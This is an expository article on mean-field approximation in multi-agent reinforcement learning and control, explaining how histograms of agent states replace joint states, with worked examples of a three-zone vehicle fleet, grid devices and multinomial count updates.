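# Mean-field approximation of large agent populations: replacing individual agents with a histogram of states

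## Background: many agents, one policy, and the cost of tracking each agent

Mean-field approximation models a large population of similar agents with a histogram, which records the number of agents in each state instead of the state of each agent. When the population is very large, randomness in what happens to individual agents averages out, so the model treats the share of agents in each state as a distribution that changes by a fixed rule. The idea comes from statistical physics. Since the mid-2000s, mathematicians, control engineers and machine-learning researchers have applied it to populations that make decisions. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) lists robot swarms, traffic, power grids, epidemics and the defence of computer networks among the uses. The approximation makes the problem small enough to solve, but it loses the exact account of who interacts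 with whom.

### From one agent to N

The usual model of a single decision maker is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states X, a set of actions U and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent sees its state x, takes an action u, receives a reward r(x, u) and moves to state x′ with transition probability p(x′|x, u). "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action.

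A policy π gives the probability π(u|x) of taking action u in state x. Its value from a starting state is the expected sum of all future rewards, r(x₀, u₀) + γ r(x₁, u₁) + γ² r(x₂, u₂) and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward today. The value V(x) of a policy also satisfies a recursion:

V(x) = Σᵤ π(u|x) ( r(x, u) + γ Σₓ′ p(x′|x, u) V(x′) )

The value of a state is the reward the agent expects now plus the expected discounted value of its next state. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2022) surveys the field using this model. Dynamic programming computes the best policy from such recursions when p and r are known, while reinforcement learning estimates it from samples when the agent can only try actions and observe the results. The simplest methods of both kinds keep a table with one number for every state-action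 pair, so the table's size is a fair first measure of a problem's difficulty.

When N agents share an environment, the joint state is the list of all their states, (x¹, …, xᴺ), where the superscripts number the agents, and the joint action is the list of all their actions. In general, the next joint state and the rewards can depend on every entry in both lists. If every agent has the same X and U, there are |X|^N joint states and |U|^N joint actions, and the table has one entry for each pair of joint state and joint action.

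Tracking every agent separately quickly becomes impractical, as in a cybersecurity model that Carmona and Laurière use as a running example. Each computer is either defended or undefended, and either infected or susceptible, which makes four states. It can either request a change of protection or leave things as they are, so a table with one entry for each pair of state and action has eight entries. A small office with twenty computers has about 1.1 trillion joint states and about a million joint actions, so its table has roughly 10¹⁸ entries, and each further computer multiplies that number by eight.

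A neural network can replace the table to save memory, but the learner still has to explore joint actions to find out which combinations work. Carmona and Laurière warn that the data and computation this takes can still grow substantially with N. When each agent affects only a few neighbours, some methods avoid the exponential growth by exploiting the sparse network, and they let the agents keep their identities and differences. Mean-field methods instead suit populations in which every agent affects all the others slightly and no single agent has much influence.

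### Exchangeable agents and the histogram

Agents are exchangeable if relabeling them changes no probability or reward. For example, if agents 3 and 7 swap states and actions, the same things happen with the same probabilities, only with the two labels swapped.

Laurière and colleagues split this into two conditions. The first is that the population is homogeneous, meaning that all agents have the same transition probabilities and the same reward function. The second is that interactions are symmetric. An agent in state x that takes action u moves to x′ with probability p(x′|x, u, μ) and collects r(x, u, μ), where μ describes the whole population without identifying individual agents. In such a model, an infected computer can harm the others only through its effect on μ, so it can't harm one particular colleague's computer specifically.

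The histogram gives the number of agents n(x) in each state x, and these counts add up to N. Dividing them by N gives the empirical distribution μ(x) = n(x)/N, the share of agents in each state. If two of three computers are infected, there are three possible joint states, one for each computer that could be healthy, and all three have the same histogram. When a single agent changes state, only two entries of μ change, each by 1/N. This is the sense in which one agent hardly matters to the others in a large population.

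*Team Optimal Control of Coupled Subsystems with Mean-Field Sharing* (Arabneydi and Mahajan, 2020) proves that a planner needs only the empirical distribution when all agents share a policy. The paper also notes that this distribution can take fewer than (N + 1)^|X| values. For the twenty computers, this bound is 194,481, compared with 1.1 trillion joint states. The bound grows polynomially with N, while the number of joint states grows exponentially.

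Polynomial growth can still be large, because the number of states is now in the exponent. The histogram therefore works well for many agents with few states each, but poorly for agents whose own states are complicated. The table for learning is even bigger if it has to count the other agents by state and action together. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) studies a population of local agents alongside one global agent. Leaving the global agent aside, the mean-field search space has size |X||U| N^(|X||U|). For the twenty computers, this is about 200 billion, which is several million times smaller than 10¹⁸ but still too large for a practical table.

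Simulation also takes less computation, though this saving is more modest. If a program computes the effect of every agent on every other, the work per time step grows as N². If the agents react only to a fixed number of population averages, the program can compute those averages once per step and then update each agent, so the work grows as N.

Authors use the term "mean field" differently. Arabneydi and Mahajan use it for the empirical distribution, for any number of agents. Others reserve it for the distribution that stands in for all the other agents when the population is infinite. With finitely many agents, the empirical distribution is random because it depends on what each agent happened to do, while the infinite-population distribution follows a fixed path unless a shock affects all agents at once. Calling the first the "empirical distribution" and the second the "mean field" distinguishes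 them.

A histogram of states is of limited use if every agent follows its own rule, because the planner would then need to know which agent is in which state to predict anything. Most of this work therefore also assumes a shared local policy, a single rule that gives each agent's action probabilities based on its own state and sometimes also on μ. In the cybersecurity model, the planner sets the probability of requesting a change of protection in each of the four states at each step. Each computer draws its action independently using the probability for its own state, so the planner picks only four numbers per step, however many computers there are.

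Arabneydi and Mahajan say that assuming identical rules is standard for large systems, for reasons of simplicity, fairness and robustness. They add that this restriction can make the group do worse than it would if each agent had its own rule.

### Where the name comes from

The "field" in "mean field" is a magnetic one. In a simple model of a magnet each atom has a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1), and each spin feels both an outside magnetic field and the pull of its neighbours. The neighbours' spins keep flipping, and each of them feels its own neighbours in turn, so the whole thing is hard to solve. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, describes how Pierre Weiss, following Pierre Curie, got around this: he replaced the fluctuating values of the neighbours by their averages. Each spin then behaves like a lone spin in a steady "effective"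 field, and the formula for a lone spin is easy. If h is the outside field, K the strength of the coupling and z the number of neighbours, the average spin m satisfies

m = tanh(h + K z m)

The average m appears on both sides of the equation because the spins respond to m, and their responses must average to m. Models of agents are circular in the same way, since the agents react to a distribution that their own reactions produce. Kadanoff traces the approach further back to Johannes van der Waals, who in 1873 used essentially this kind of equation for the pressure of a fluid.

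When a spin has only a few neighbours, averaging over them discards fluctuations that matter, so the result is right only in broad outline. For a one-dimensional chain of spins the result is wrong, because averaging predicts that the spins will line up, which they never do above absolute zero. Averaging can be very accurate in the electrodynamics of ordinary materials, where a huge number of charges act on each other over long distances. A population in which every agent reacts to the distribution of all N agents looks more like those materials than like spins with few neighbours. This is some reason to expect averaging to work well, but its accuracy depends on N and on the dynamics.

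Unlike particles, agents make choices. Laurière and colleagues credit the step from particles to decision makers to two groups working at about the same time, Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines in 2006 and Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions in 2007.

### Cooperation, competition and "learning"

The best policy depends on whose reward the agents are trying to maximize. In mean-field control the agents cooperate, and a planner looks for the one policy that gives the population the highest average reward, taking into account that changing the policy changes the distribution. In a mean-field game each agent maximizes its own reward and treats the distribution as given, since one agent among very many can't shift it. A solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that is a best response to the distribution it generates when everyone follows it. The exploitability of a policy is the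 most that one agent could gain by abandoning it while all the others keep following it, so it is zero at an exact equilibrium. *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games* (2022) uses exploitability to judge learned policies. The control problem and the game can have opposite solutions. In a mean-field prisoner's dilemma that Laurière and colleagues describe, if a share c of the population cooperates, a cooperator gets 3c − (1 − c) and a defector gets 4c. When everyone cooperates, each agent gets 3. This is the highest possible average, so it solves the control problem, but a lone defector would get 4, so the exploitability is 1. When everyone defects, each agent gets 0 and a lone cooperator would get −1, so the exploitability is zero and universal defection is the solution of the game.

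The word "learning" is ambiguous too. Game theorists use it for the process by which players adjust to each other over time and perhaps settle into an equilibrium, while in machine learning it means getting better at a task with data. Most mean-field work on cooperative agents uses the second meaning. A central learner trains one policy and every agent runs a copy, which Carmona and Laurière describe as "centralized learning leading to decentralized execution". No computer in the cybersecurity model learns by itself. Even for mean-field games, the algorithms typically train a single representative agent against a distribution and assume that every other agent behaves the same way.

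Alternatively, each agent can run its own learning algorithm and treat the others as part of its environment. This is simple to set up, but the environment then changes whenever the other agents learn, and the classical convergence proofs for single-agent methods assume a fixed environment. Central training avoids much of this problem because there is only one learner.

To run the trained policy, an agent needs only its own state and, if the policy uses it, the current distribution. Arabneydi and Mahajan suggest that a base station in a mobile network or the operator of a power grid could measure the distribution and broadcast it, while a team of robots could compute it by exchanging messages.

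### A three-zone example

A small fleet is enough to show how the pieces fit together. Ten vehicles serve a city with three zones. Six vehicles stand in zone 1, three in zone 2 and one in zone 3, so the histogram is n = (6, 3, 1). All ten follow the same policy, and under that policy a vehicle moves in one time step with these probabilities:

| From | To zone 1 | To zone 2 | To zone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
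| Zone 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Zone 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Zone 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The table combines the policy and the transition probabilities. A vehicle in zone x moves to zone y with probability Σᵤ π(u|x) p(y|x, u), where the sum is over the actions it might take in zone x. Each vehicle draws its next zone independently of the other nine.

The example is easier than most real fleets in that its probabilities don't depend on how crowded a zone is, so the vehicles share a policy but don't affect each other's movements. With congestion, each row of the table would depend on μ, and a vehicle leaving zone 1 would have different probabilities when the zone was full than when it was nearly empty.

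## Why the histogram is enough for a finite population

The ten vehicles of the three-zone fleet can produce the histogram n = (6, 3, 1) in 10!/(6! 3! 1!) = 840 ways, so a planner who sees only the histogram knows much less than one who tracks every vehicle. But if the vehicles are exchangeable and share a policy, the extra knowledge doesn't improve the planner's decisions, even in a fleet of ten vehicles or two. Arabneydi and Mahajan prove this by replacing the N decision makers with a single one.

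### One coordinator instead of N agents

In their model the sets X and U are finite, and the agents' starting states are independent draws from one distribution. Agent i then moves from xⁱ to

f(xⁱ, uⁱ, wⁱ, μ)

where uⁱ is its action and wⁱ is random noise, independent across agents and from step to step. The function f and the distribution of the noise are the same for every agent. Each agent knows its own state and the history of the empirical distribution μ, but not the other agents' states. The agents want to minimise their expected total cost over T steps.

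Dynamic programming is designed for a single decision maker, but here N agents act on different information, and none of them has all of it. Arabneydi and Mahajan use a method that Mahajan had developed with Ashutosh Nayyar and Demosthenis Teneketzis to separate what all the agents know (the history of μ) from what each knows privately (its own state). They then imagine a coordinator who sees only the common information. Because the coordinator doesn't know which agent is in which state, it announces a map γ from states to actions, such as "stay if you are in zone 1, otherwise drive to zone 1", and each agent applies the map to its own state.

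Every shared policy corresponds to a strategy for the coordinator with the same expected cost, and vice versa, so solving the coordinator's problem solves the original one. The agents don't need a real coordinator, because they all see μ and can each work out the same map, provided they agree on how to break ties.

The coordinator still doesn't know the joint state. Under the general method, it would keep a probability for each of the ten vehicles' 59,049 joint states and plan for every possible list of these probabilities. Arabneydi and Mahajan point out that the complexity of this method grows doubly exponentially with N. They avoid this growth by using the symmetry between the agents.

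### All matching arrangements are equally likely

The key lemma is that, given the history of μ and of the coordinator's maps, all arrangements that match the current histogram are equally likely. For the histogram (6, 3, 1), each of the 840 arrangements has probability 1/840, whatever the earlier histograms and maps were.

The proof is by induction over time. At the start, the probability of an arrangement is a product of one factor per vehicle, all from the same distribution, so reordering the vehicles doesn't change it. Suppose the lemma holds at some step. Take any way the fleet could move to a new arrangement, and swap the labels of two vehicles, say 3 and 7, in the old arrangement, the noise and the new arrangement. Under the induction assumption, the swapped version is just as likely as the original, because both vehicles use the same map γ, the same f and the same noise distribution.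 The two new arrangements are therefore equally likely. Any two arrangements with the same histogram differ only by a series of such swaps, so they are equally likely too. The argument would fail if vehicles 3 and 7 followed different rules, because swapping their labels would change what the vehicles do.

The expected cost of a step is now a plain average. If ℓ is the cost as a function of the joint state and joint action, and H(μ) is the set of joint states whose distribution is μ, then the expected cost is

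c(μ, γ) = (1/|H(μ)|) Σ ℓ(x, γ(x¹), …, γ(xᴺ)), summed over all x in H(μ)

This depends only on μ and γ. The cost ℓ doesn't have to be symmetric. For example, suppose the fleet's owner pays a fee only when vehicle 3 is in zone 1. Given the histogram (6, 3, 1), the probability of this is 6/10, which is all the coordinator needs to compute the expected fee.

The same averaging shows that the probabilities of the next distribution μ′ depend only on the current μ and γ. (They come from multinomial draws, one for each occupied state.) So μ has both properties that dynamic programming requires of a state: it determines the expected cost of each choice and the probabilities of what comes next. This gives the recursion

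V_t(μ) = min over γ of { c_t(μ, γ) + E[ V_{t+1}(μ′) | μ, γ ] }, with V_{T+1} = 0

The planner starts at the last step and works backwards, trying every map γ for every histogram. The best map depends only on the current histogram, so the agents don't need the history. The result also holds for an infinite horizon with discounting, and for random policies, where γ assigns action probabilities to each state instead of a single action.

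Each step of the argument relies on different assumptions:

| Step | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Replacing the agents with a coordinator | All agents see μ and follow the same rule |
| Equal likelihood of matching arrangements | Same starting distribution, dynamics, noise distribution and rule for all agents; starting states and noise independent across agents |
| Expected cost depends only on μ and γ | Equal likelihood; any cost function |
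| Next distribution depends only on μ and γ | Equal likelihood; noise independent from step to step |
| Dynamic program | Both of these properties of μ |

### Weaker assumptions

Some of these assumptions are stronger than necessary. Gast, Gaujal and Le Boudec (2010), in *Mean field for Markov Decision Processes*, study a central controller who picks one action for a whole system of passive objects. They assume only that relabelling the objects before and after a step leaves the step's probability unchanged. The objects' moves can therefore depend on each other, as when only one object can move at a time. They prove that for any given sequence of actions the empirical distribution is still a Markov chain. This holds because each of the 840 arrangements leads to a given next histogram with the same probability, so it doesn't matter how likely each arrangement was. The arrangements then need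 to be equally likely only for costs that single out particular agents.

Gast and colleagues note that their assumption requires an object's state to include everything relevant about it. If some vehicles have a low battery and this affects where they can drive, "zone 1, low battery" and "zone 1, charged" are different states, so three zones become six states.

Bäuerle (2021), in *Mean Field Markov Decision Processes*, drops the shared rule as well. A central controller sees every agent, can give different actions to two agents in the same state, and maximises the agents' average reward. All agents have the same dynamics and reward function. Bäuerle proves that the best achievable value from any starting arrangement equals the best value in a problem whose state is the empirical distribution. The result also holds when a random shock hits all agents at once.

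The planner's action in this problem is a count of how many agents in each state take each action, rather than a map from states to actions. In Bäuerle's example, five agents stand on the corners of a triangle, with two at corner 1, one at corner 2 and two at corner 3. The controller sends one agent from corner 1 towards corner 2 and the other towards corner 3. It doesn't matter which agent goes where, but it may matter that they split up. With a shared random rule, each would toss a coin, and half the time both would head for the same corner. So the histogram is still an exact state here, but a shared rule can do worse than a controller who assigns actions individually.

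This gap closes in continuous time. In *Continuous-time mean field Markov decision models*, Bäuerle and Höfer (2023) consider agents that change state one at a time, at random moments. They show that a planner who sees only the distribution and sets one randomized rule per state can do as well as one who gives every agent its own rule. The rate at which agents leave a state depends only on the average of those agents' rules, so giving all of them the average rule changes nothing.

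If there are several types of agent, the planner needs one histogram for each type. *Mean-Field Systems with Heterogeneous Subteams* (Braun, Sanjari and colleagues, 2026) proves that this representation is exact for any finite number of types, as long as agents of the same type are interchangeable. If five of the ten vehicles are electric and five run on petrol, each group has 21 possible histograms, so there are 21 × 21 = 441 combinations.

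Agents may also see the histogram only through noisy measurements. Arabneydi and Mahajan show that the coordinator must then keep a probability for each possible histogram. This is still exact, but the coordinator's state is now a list of probabilities that can vary continuously, which makes the problem much harder to solve.

### Counting the histograms

The number of histograms of N agents over |X| states is

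C(N + |X| − 1, |X| − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. To see why, draw the N agents as dots in a row and insert |X| − 1 dividers to separate the states. Each placement of the dividers gives one histogram. Ten vehicles and two dividers take up 12 positions, and there are C(12, 2) = 66 ways to choose two of them for the dividers. For the office with twenty computers and four states, the exact count is 1,771, far below the bound of 194,481.

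| States per agent | Agents | Histograms | Joint states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 66 | 59,049 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 501,501 | 3¹⁰⁰⁰, about 10⁴⁷⁷ |
| 10 | 10 | 92,378 | 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 1,000 | about 3 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 100 | 10 | about 4 × 10¹³ | 10²⁰ |

A computer can easily list every histogram for even a thousand vehicles if there are three zones, but not if there are ten. Merging arrangements reduces the number of joint states by at most a factor of N!, which is about 3.6 million for ten agents. That isn't enough if each agent has 100 possible states. The number of maps γ, |U|^|X|, also grows quickly. In a city with ten zones where a vehicle can drive from any zone to any other, the planner has to compare 10¹⁰ maps for every histogram.

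Real fleets can easily exceed these limits. *Policy Gradient With Value Function Approximation For Collective Multiagent Planning* (2018) also plans with counts, and its experiments include a fleet of about 8,000 taxis. Even with only ten zones, a fleet of that size has about 4 × 10²⁹ possible histograms, so a planner has to approximate the value function instead of listing its values. Bäuerle and Höfer also warn that solving the histogram problem may be inefficient when N is large. Their two-state example, which has N + 1 histograms in place of 2ᴺ joint states, is close to the best case.

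### A hundred devices on a power grid

Arabneydi and Mahajan's example is of this favourable kind. A grid operator manages 100 devices, each in state 1 or state 2, and wants 70% of them in state 1. Without intervention, a device moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.75 and from state 2 to state 1 with probability 0.375. In the long run, a third of the devices are in state 1 on average, which is also the average share at the start.

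The operator can leave a device alone at no cost, push it towards state 1 at a cost of 0.1, or push it towards state 2 at a cost of 0.2. A push works with probability 0.8, and otherwise the device moves as if left alone. The cost of each step is the average cost of the operator's actions plus a penalty for missing the target distribution ζ = (0.7, 0.3). The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σₓ μ(x) log(μ(x)/ζ(x)), which is zero when the distribution μ equals ζ. The discount factor is 0.9.

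One hundred devices with two states each have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) joint states but only 101 histograms. With three actions, there are nine maps from states to actions, so the dynamic program has to compare only 909 pairs of histogram and map. Arabneydi and Mahajan solve it and plot the optimal rule against the share of devices in state 1.

With a third of the devices in state 1, the penalty is about 0.29 per step. One of the nine maps pushes only the devices already in state 1, to keep them there. Using this map at every step would keep about 71% of the devices in state 1 on average, and the pushes would add about 0.07 per step. The optimal rule can do better by switching maps when the share in state 1 drifts.

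### Counting policies instead of agents

The smart-grid devices all know the current distribution, but each agent in a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) receives only private observations. Its policy specifies an action for every sequence of observations it might receive. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) explains that replacing individual agents with counts can be counterproductive in this setting.

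If 12 interchangeable agents each choose action a or b, there are 495 ways for eight to choose a and four to choose b. All of them have the same effect, so one entry in the model can replace 495. Observations can be counted the same way. In a 2022 paper, Tanya Braun and others used such counts throughout, including in the policies, and found that the model shrank but the number of policies grew enormously.

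Counting can increase the number of policies even with only two time steps. If there are two possible actions and two possible observations, an agent picks a first action and then an action for each observation, so it has 2³ = 8 policies. Twelve agents have 8¹² joint policies, or about 7 × 10¹⁰. In the counting version, the group picks one of 13 action histograms, then one for each of the 13 possible observation histograms. That makes 13¹⁴ policies, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, which is more than 50,000 times as many.

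Karabulut and Braun leave each agent's observations and actions as they are and count how many agents follow each policy. Twelve agents can be divided among eight policies in C(19, 7) = 50,388 ways. The agents don't have to share a policy, and the best achievable value is the same as in the original problem. Karabulut and Braun prove that the number of policy histograms and the time needed to solve the problem both grow polynomially with N when the horizon, the sets of actions and observations, and the number of agent types are fixed.

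Policies now take the place of states, and there can be very many of them. With three time steps, each agent in the example has 128 policies, and the number of policy histograms rises to about 7 × 10¹⁶. Karabulut and Braun acknowledge that the exponent can still be large. They also work through a standard test problem in which two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors. Over two steps each agent has 27 policies, which makes 729 joint policies, and counting how many agents use each policy reduces this only to 378. They conclude that the method helps only when there are many agents relative to the number of policies.

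### Tasks that depend on counts

Sometimes the agents move independently and only the task connects them. *Compressing Correct-by-Design Synthesis for Stochastic Homogeneous Multi-Agent Systems with Counting LTL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks such as "fewer than half the agents may be in region A until at least a third are in region B". They write these tasks in counting linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how many agents do something and in what order. Their program computes policies and a guaranteed minimum probability that the group completes the task.

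In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, each agent has 100 possible states, so eight agents have about 3 × 10¹¹ histograms, too many to list. They instead use the symmetry by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences of events that complete the task. Since the agents move independently, the probability of each sequence is a product with one factor per agent, and each factor can be stored as 100 numbers, one for each starting state.

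The difficulty is the number of sequences. The condition "at least one of six agents is in region A" holds for 63 combinations of agents, though the number of agents in A can then take only six values. The program tracks the combinations, but it computes and stores a factor only once when several agents share it. It also groups similar combinations and drops very unlikely sequences, so the result is a lower bound on the probability of success.

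For the task with regions A and B, this used almost ten times less memory with eight agents than an earlier method, which ran out of memory with more than eight. For two other tasks, memory and running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents, from 3 to 18. Those tasks used only the conditions "all agents" and "at least one agent". Thresholds such as half or a quarter of the agents are harder because many more combinations satisfy them.

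## How the histogram is updated: multinomial draws under a shared policy

A program can sample the next histogram without making a draw for every agent. All agents in one state face the same probabilities, so the program only has to draw how many of them take each action, and then how many of those end up in each state. Both sets of counts follow a multinomial distribution. If n items fall into categories independently and with the same probabilities p, the counts in the categories follow Multinomial(n, p). For example, the numbers of ones, twos and so on in sixty rolls of a die are one draw from such a distribution.

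### One step of the update

Starting from a histogram n with distribution μ = n/N, one time step works as follows:

1. For each state x, draw the number of agents that take each action, n(x, ·), from Multinomial(n(x), π(·|x, μ)).
2. For each pair (x, u), draw the number of agents that move to each state, n(x, u, ·), from Multinomial(n(x, u), p(·|x, u, μ)).
3. Add up the arrivals in each state: n′(y) = Σₓ Σᵤ n(x, u, y).

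The table for the three-zone fleet combines actions and movements. Suppose a vehicle in zone 1 either waits at a taxi rank or cruises for passengers, each with probability 0.5. A waiting vehicle ends the step in zones 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and a cruising one with probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Averaging these gives the table's row for zone 1, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). In one run, four of the six vehicles in zone 1 might wait and two cruise. Three of the waiting vehicles might stay in zone 1 and the fourth take a passenger to zone 3, while both cruising vehicles end up in zone 2. Zone 1 then contributes (3, 2, 1) to the next histogram. If zone 2 contributes (1, 2, 0) and zone 3 contributes (0, 0, 1), the next histogram is (4, 4, 2).

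Zhang, Xue and Zheng (2026), in *Exact Fast Batch Simulation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, prove that these draws give the counts the same joint distribution as simulating every path and counting afterwards. They study many separate runs of a single agent, which is mathematically the same as many agents that don't affect each other. When agents do affect each other through μ, the argument still works one step at a time, because the current histogram fixes all the probabilities for the next step.

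### When one draw per state is enough

If the transition probabilities depend only on an agent's own state, its own action and μ, the first two steps merge. As in the three-zone table, an agent moves from state x to state y with probability

pₓ(y) = Σᵤ π(u|x, μ) p(y|x, u, μ)

and the program can draw the destinations of all n(x) agents from Multinomial(n(x), pₓ). The program still needs the separate action counts if it has to record the rewards that the agents actually received and these depend on their actions.

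The draws can't be merged if the agents' movements depend on how many of them chose each action. *Collective Multiagent Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Kumar and Lau, 2017) tests its planning method on robots crossing a grid where each edge has a capacity of four. A robot crosses an edge with probability 0.8 if the edge is below capacity, but only 0.1 if too many robots try at once.

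Suppose six robots stand in one cell and each tries a certain edge with probability 0.5. On average three try, which is below capacity, so a planner working with averages would expect 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 robots to get across. But five or six robots try about 11% of the time, and then hardly any of them succeed. If four robots are within capacity, the true expected number is 2.0. A merged draw that used the right average probability for each robot (about 0.33) would give the right expected number but the wrong distribution, because it treats the robots as independent when the same congestion affects them all. All six would get across about once in 700 draws, compared with about once in 64 million in the actual model.

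The same issue arises when actions change something that all agents share. *Mean-Field Control based Approximation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a global state alongside the agents' local states, and the next global state depends on the distribution of actions as well as on μ. The policy, μ and the global state determine the action distribution in an infinite population. With finitely many agents, the share of agents taking each action varies by chance, so a simulation has to draw these shares before updating the global state.

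### A sum of multinomials, with smaller variance than a single one

It is tempting to simplify further and draw the whole next histogram from one multinomial. The ten vehicles would then each land in zones 1, 2 and 3 with the average probabilities (0.37, 0.39, 0.24). This is generally wrong. As Carrizo Vergara, Kéry and Hefley (2025) show in *The evolving categories multinomial distribution*, the next histogram, given the current one, is a sum of independent multinomials, one for each current state:

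n′ = Σₓ Multinomial(n(x), pₓ)

The difference is clearest when no vehicle ever moves. The next histogram is then certain to be (6, 3, 1) again, but a single multinomial with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) would redraw the counts at random at every step, even though its mean is correct.

Lin, Wang and Hong (2022), in *The Poisson Multinomial Distribution and Its Applications*, study the more general case in which each item has its own probabilities. They give the mean and covariance, which are easy to derive. Represent a vehicle's next zone by a vector with a 1 for that zone and 0 for the others. For a vehicle that starts in zone x, the mean of this vector is pₓ, and the variance of the entry for zone y is pₓ(y)(1 − pₓ(y)). Two entries can't both be 1, so the covariance of the entries for zones y and z is −pₓ(y)pₓ(z). As a matrix, this is diag(pₓ) − pₓpₓᵀ, where diag(pₓ) has the probabilities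 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The vehicles move independently given the current histogram, so their means and covariances add up:

E[n′ | n] = Σₓ n(x) pₓ

Cov[n′ | n] = Σₓ n(x) (diag(pₓ) − pₓpₓᵀ)

For zone 1, the expected count is 6 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 3.7, and the variance is 6 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.16 + 1 × 0.09 = 2.07.

| Zone | Expected count | Variance | Variance under a single multinomial |
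|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 2.07 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 2.19 | 2.38 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.68 | 1.82 |

The single multinomial has the larger variance in every zone because it does not use what the planner knows about where the vehicles are now. For each zone, the difference in variance is N times the variance of pₓ(y) across the fleet, which is zero only if vehicles everywhere have the same chance of reaching that zone.

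The single multinomial is right if the planner doesn't know the current histogram, only that each vehicle's zone is an independent draw from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Each vehicle's next zone is then an independent draw from (0.37, 0.39, 0.24), and the uncertainty about the starting zones adds the missing 0.26 to zone 1's variance. Carrizo Vergara and colleagues prove that this holds at any single time for agents that move independently. It generally fails if the agents react to the actual histogram, because they then all respond to the same random quantity.

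The covariance also shows how quickly the randomness shrinks as the fleet grows. With 10 vehicles, zone 1's next share has a standard deviation of √2.07/10 = 0.144. With 1,000 vehicles in the same shares, so that n = (600, 300, 100), the variance of the count is 207 and the standard deviation of the share is √207/1000 = 0.0144. A fleet a hundred times larger therefore has the same expected share, 0.37, but fluctuations a tenth the size.

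### The probability of a sequence of count tables

Nguyen and colleagues built a planning model around these counts, and *Policy Gradient With Value Function Approximation For Collective Multiagent Planning* extends it into the collective Dec-POMDP. All agents have the same starting distribution, and the planner looks for one policy that maximises their total expected reward over a fixed number of steps. An agent's transition probabilities and rewards depend on its own state and action and on the histogram. In the original model, an agent sees its own state and the number of agents in that state. The extended model allows any observation based on the agent's state and the histogram, so a taxi driver might also see the number of taxis in neighbouring zones. The model can include several types of agent, and outside conditions that the agents don't influence, such as demand for taxis.

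Let n_t(x), n_t(x, u) and n_t(x, u, y) be the counts at time t, and let P₁ be the starting distribution. Nguyen and colleagues write the probability of a whole sequence of count tables as a product h × f, with

f = Πₓ P₁(x)^{n₁(x)} × Π_t [ Π_{x,u} π(u|x, n_t)^{n_t(x,u)} × Π_{x,u,y} p(y|x, u, n_t)^{n_t(x,u,y)} ]

h = N!/Πₓ n₁(x)! × Π_t Πₓ [ n_t(x)! / Π_{u,y} n_t(x, u, y)! ]

Here f is the probability of one particular set of individual paths. It is a product of one factor for each choice and each movement, with equal factors written as powers. Every set of paths with the same tables has the same f, and h is the number of such sets.

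The step from (6, 3, 1) to (4, 4, 2) is an example, leaving the actions aside. The six vehicles in zone 1 split (3, 2, 1), which can happen in 60 ways. The three in zone 2 split (1, 2, 0), which can happen in 3 ways, and the one in zone 3 stays there. Together that makes 180 ways, each with a probability of about 0.000097, so this table of movements has a probability of about 1.7%.

In total, 25 different tables of movements lead from (6, 3, 1) to (4, 4, 2), and their probabilities add up to 8.8%. The single multinomial would give the same change a probability of 7.9%.

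A planner can evaluate a policy by running the multinomial update many times and averaging the total rewards, without computing any of these probabilities. This works because the population's total reward in one step, Σₓ,ᵤ n(x, u) r(x, u, n), depends only on the counts. The average estimates the same quantity as simulating every agent and is just as accurate for a given number of runs.

Earlier planning methods for such problems avoided sampling by replacing the random counts n with their expected values. If f(n) now stands for the total reward given the counts, these methods computed f(E[n]) instead of the correct objective, E[f(n)]. In the six-robot example, using expected counts gives 2.4 successful crossings, but the true average is 2.0.

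Nguyen and colleagues compared the two approaches with 20 robots on grids from 5 × 5 to 10 × 10. Policies that reacted to the counts consistently earned over 20% more than the best earlier method. Policies that ignored the counts but were trained on sampled ones earned about 5% to 10% more. Sampling thus accounts for only part of the improvement, and the rest comes from letting the robots react to congestion. The test was designed to make coordination matter, and using expected counts should hurt performance much less where the probabilities change smoothly with crowding.

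### The cost of a step

A program can draw from a multinomial with q categories by making q − 1 binomial draws. It first draws how many items fall into the first category, then how many of the rest fall into the second, and so on. Zhang and colleagues assume that a binomial draw takes the same time regardless of the number of items. The two-stage update needs one draw over |U| actions for each state and one draw over |X| destinations for each state-action pair, so the work per step grows as |X|²|U|. Simulating the agents one by one takes work proportional to N. With the merged update, the three-zone fleet needs six binomial draws per step, however many vehicles it has.

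Zhang and colleagues tested this on problems with up to 15 states, 10 actions and 10 time steps. The ordinary simulator's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of runs, up to the 100 million tested. The count-based simulator's running time stayed nearly constant up to 10¹⁵ runs. They also checked whether a planning algorithm made equally large errors with data from either simulator. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the difference contained zero. Three exceptions are slightly more than the one or two that chance would usually produce, but each interval is based on only ten runs per simulator, and the two simulators have been proved equivalent.

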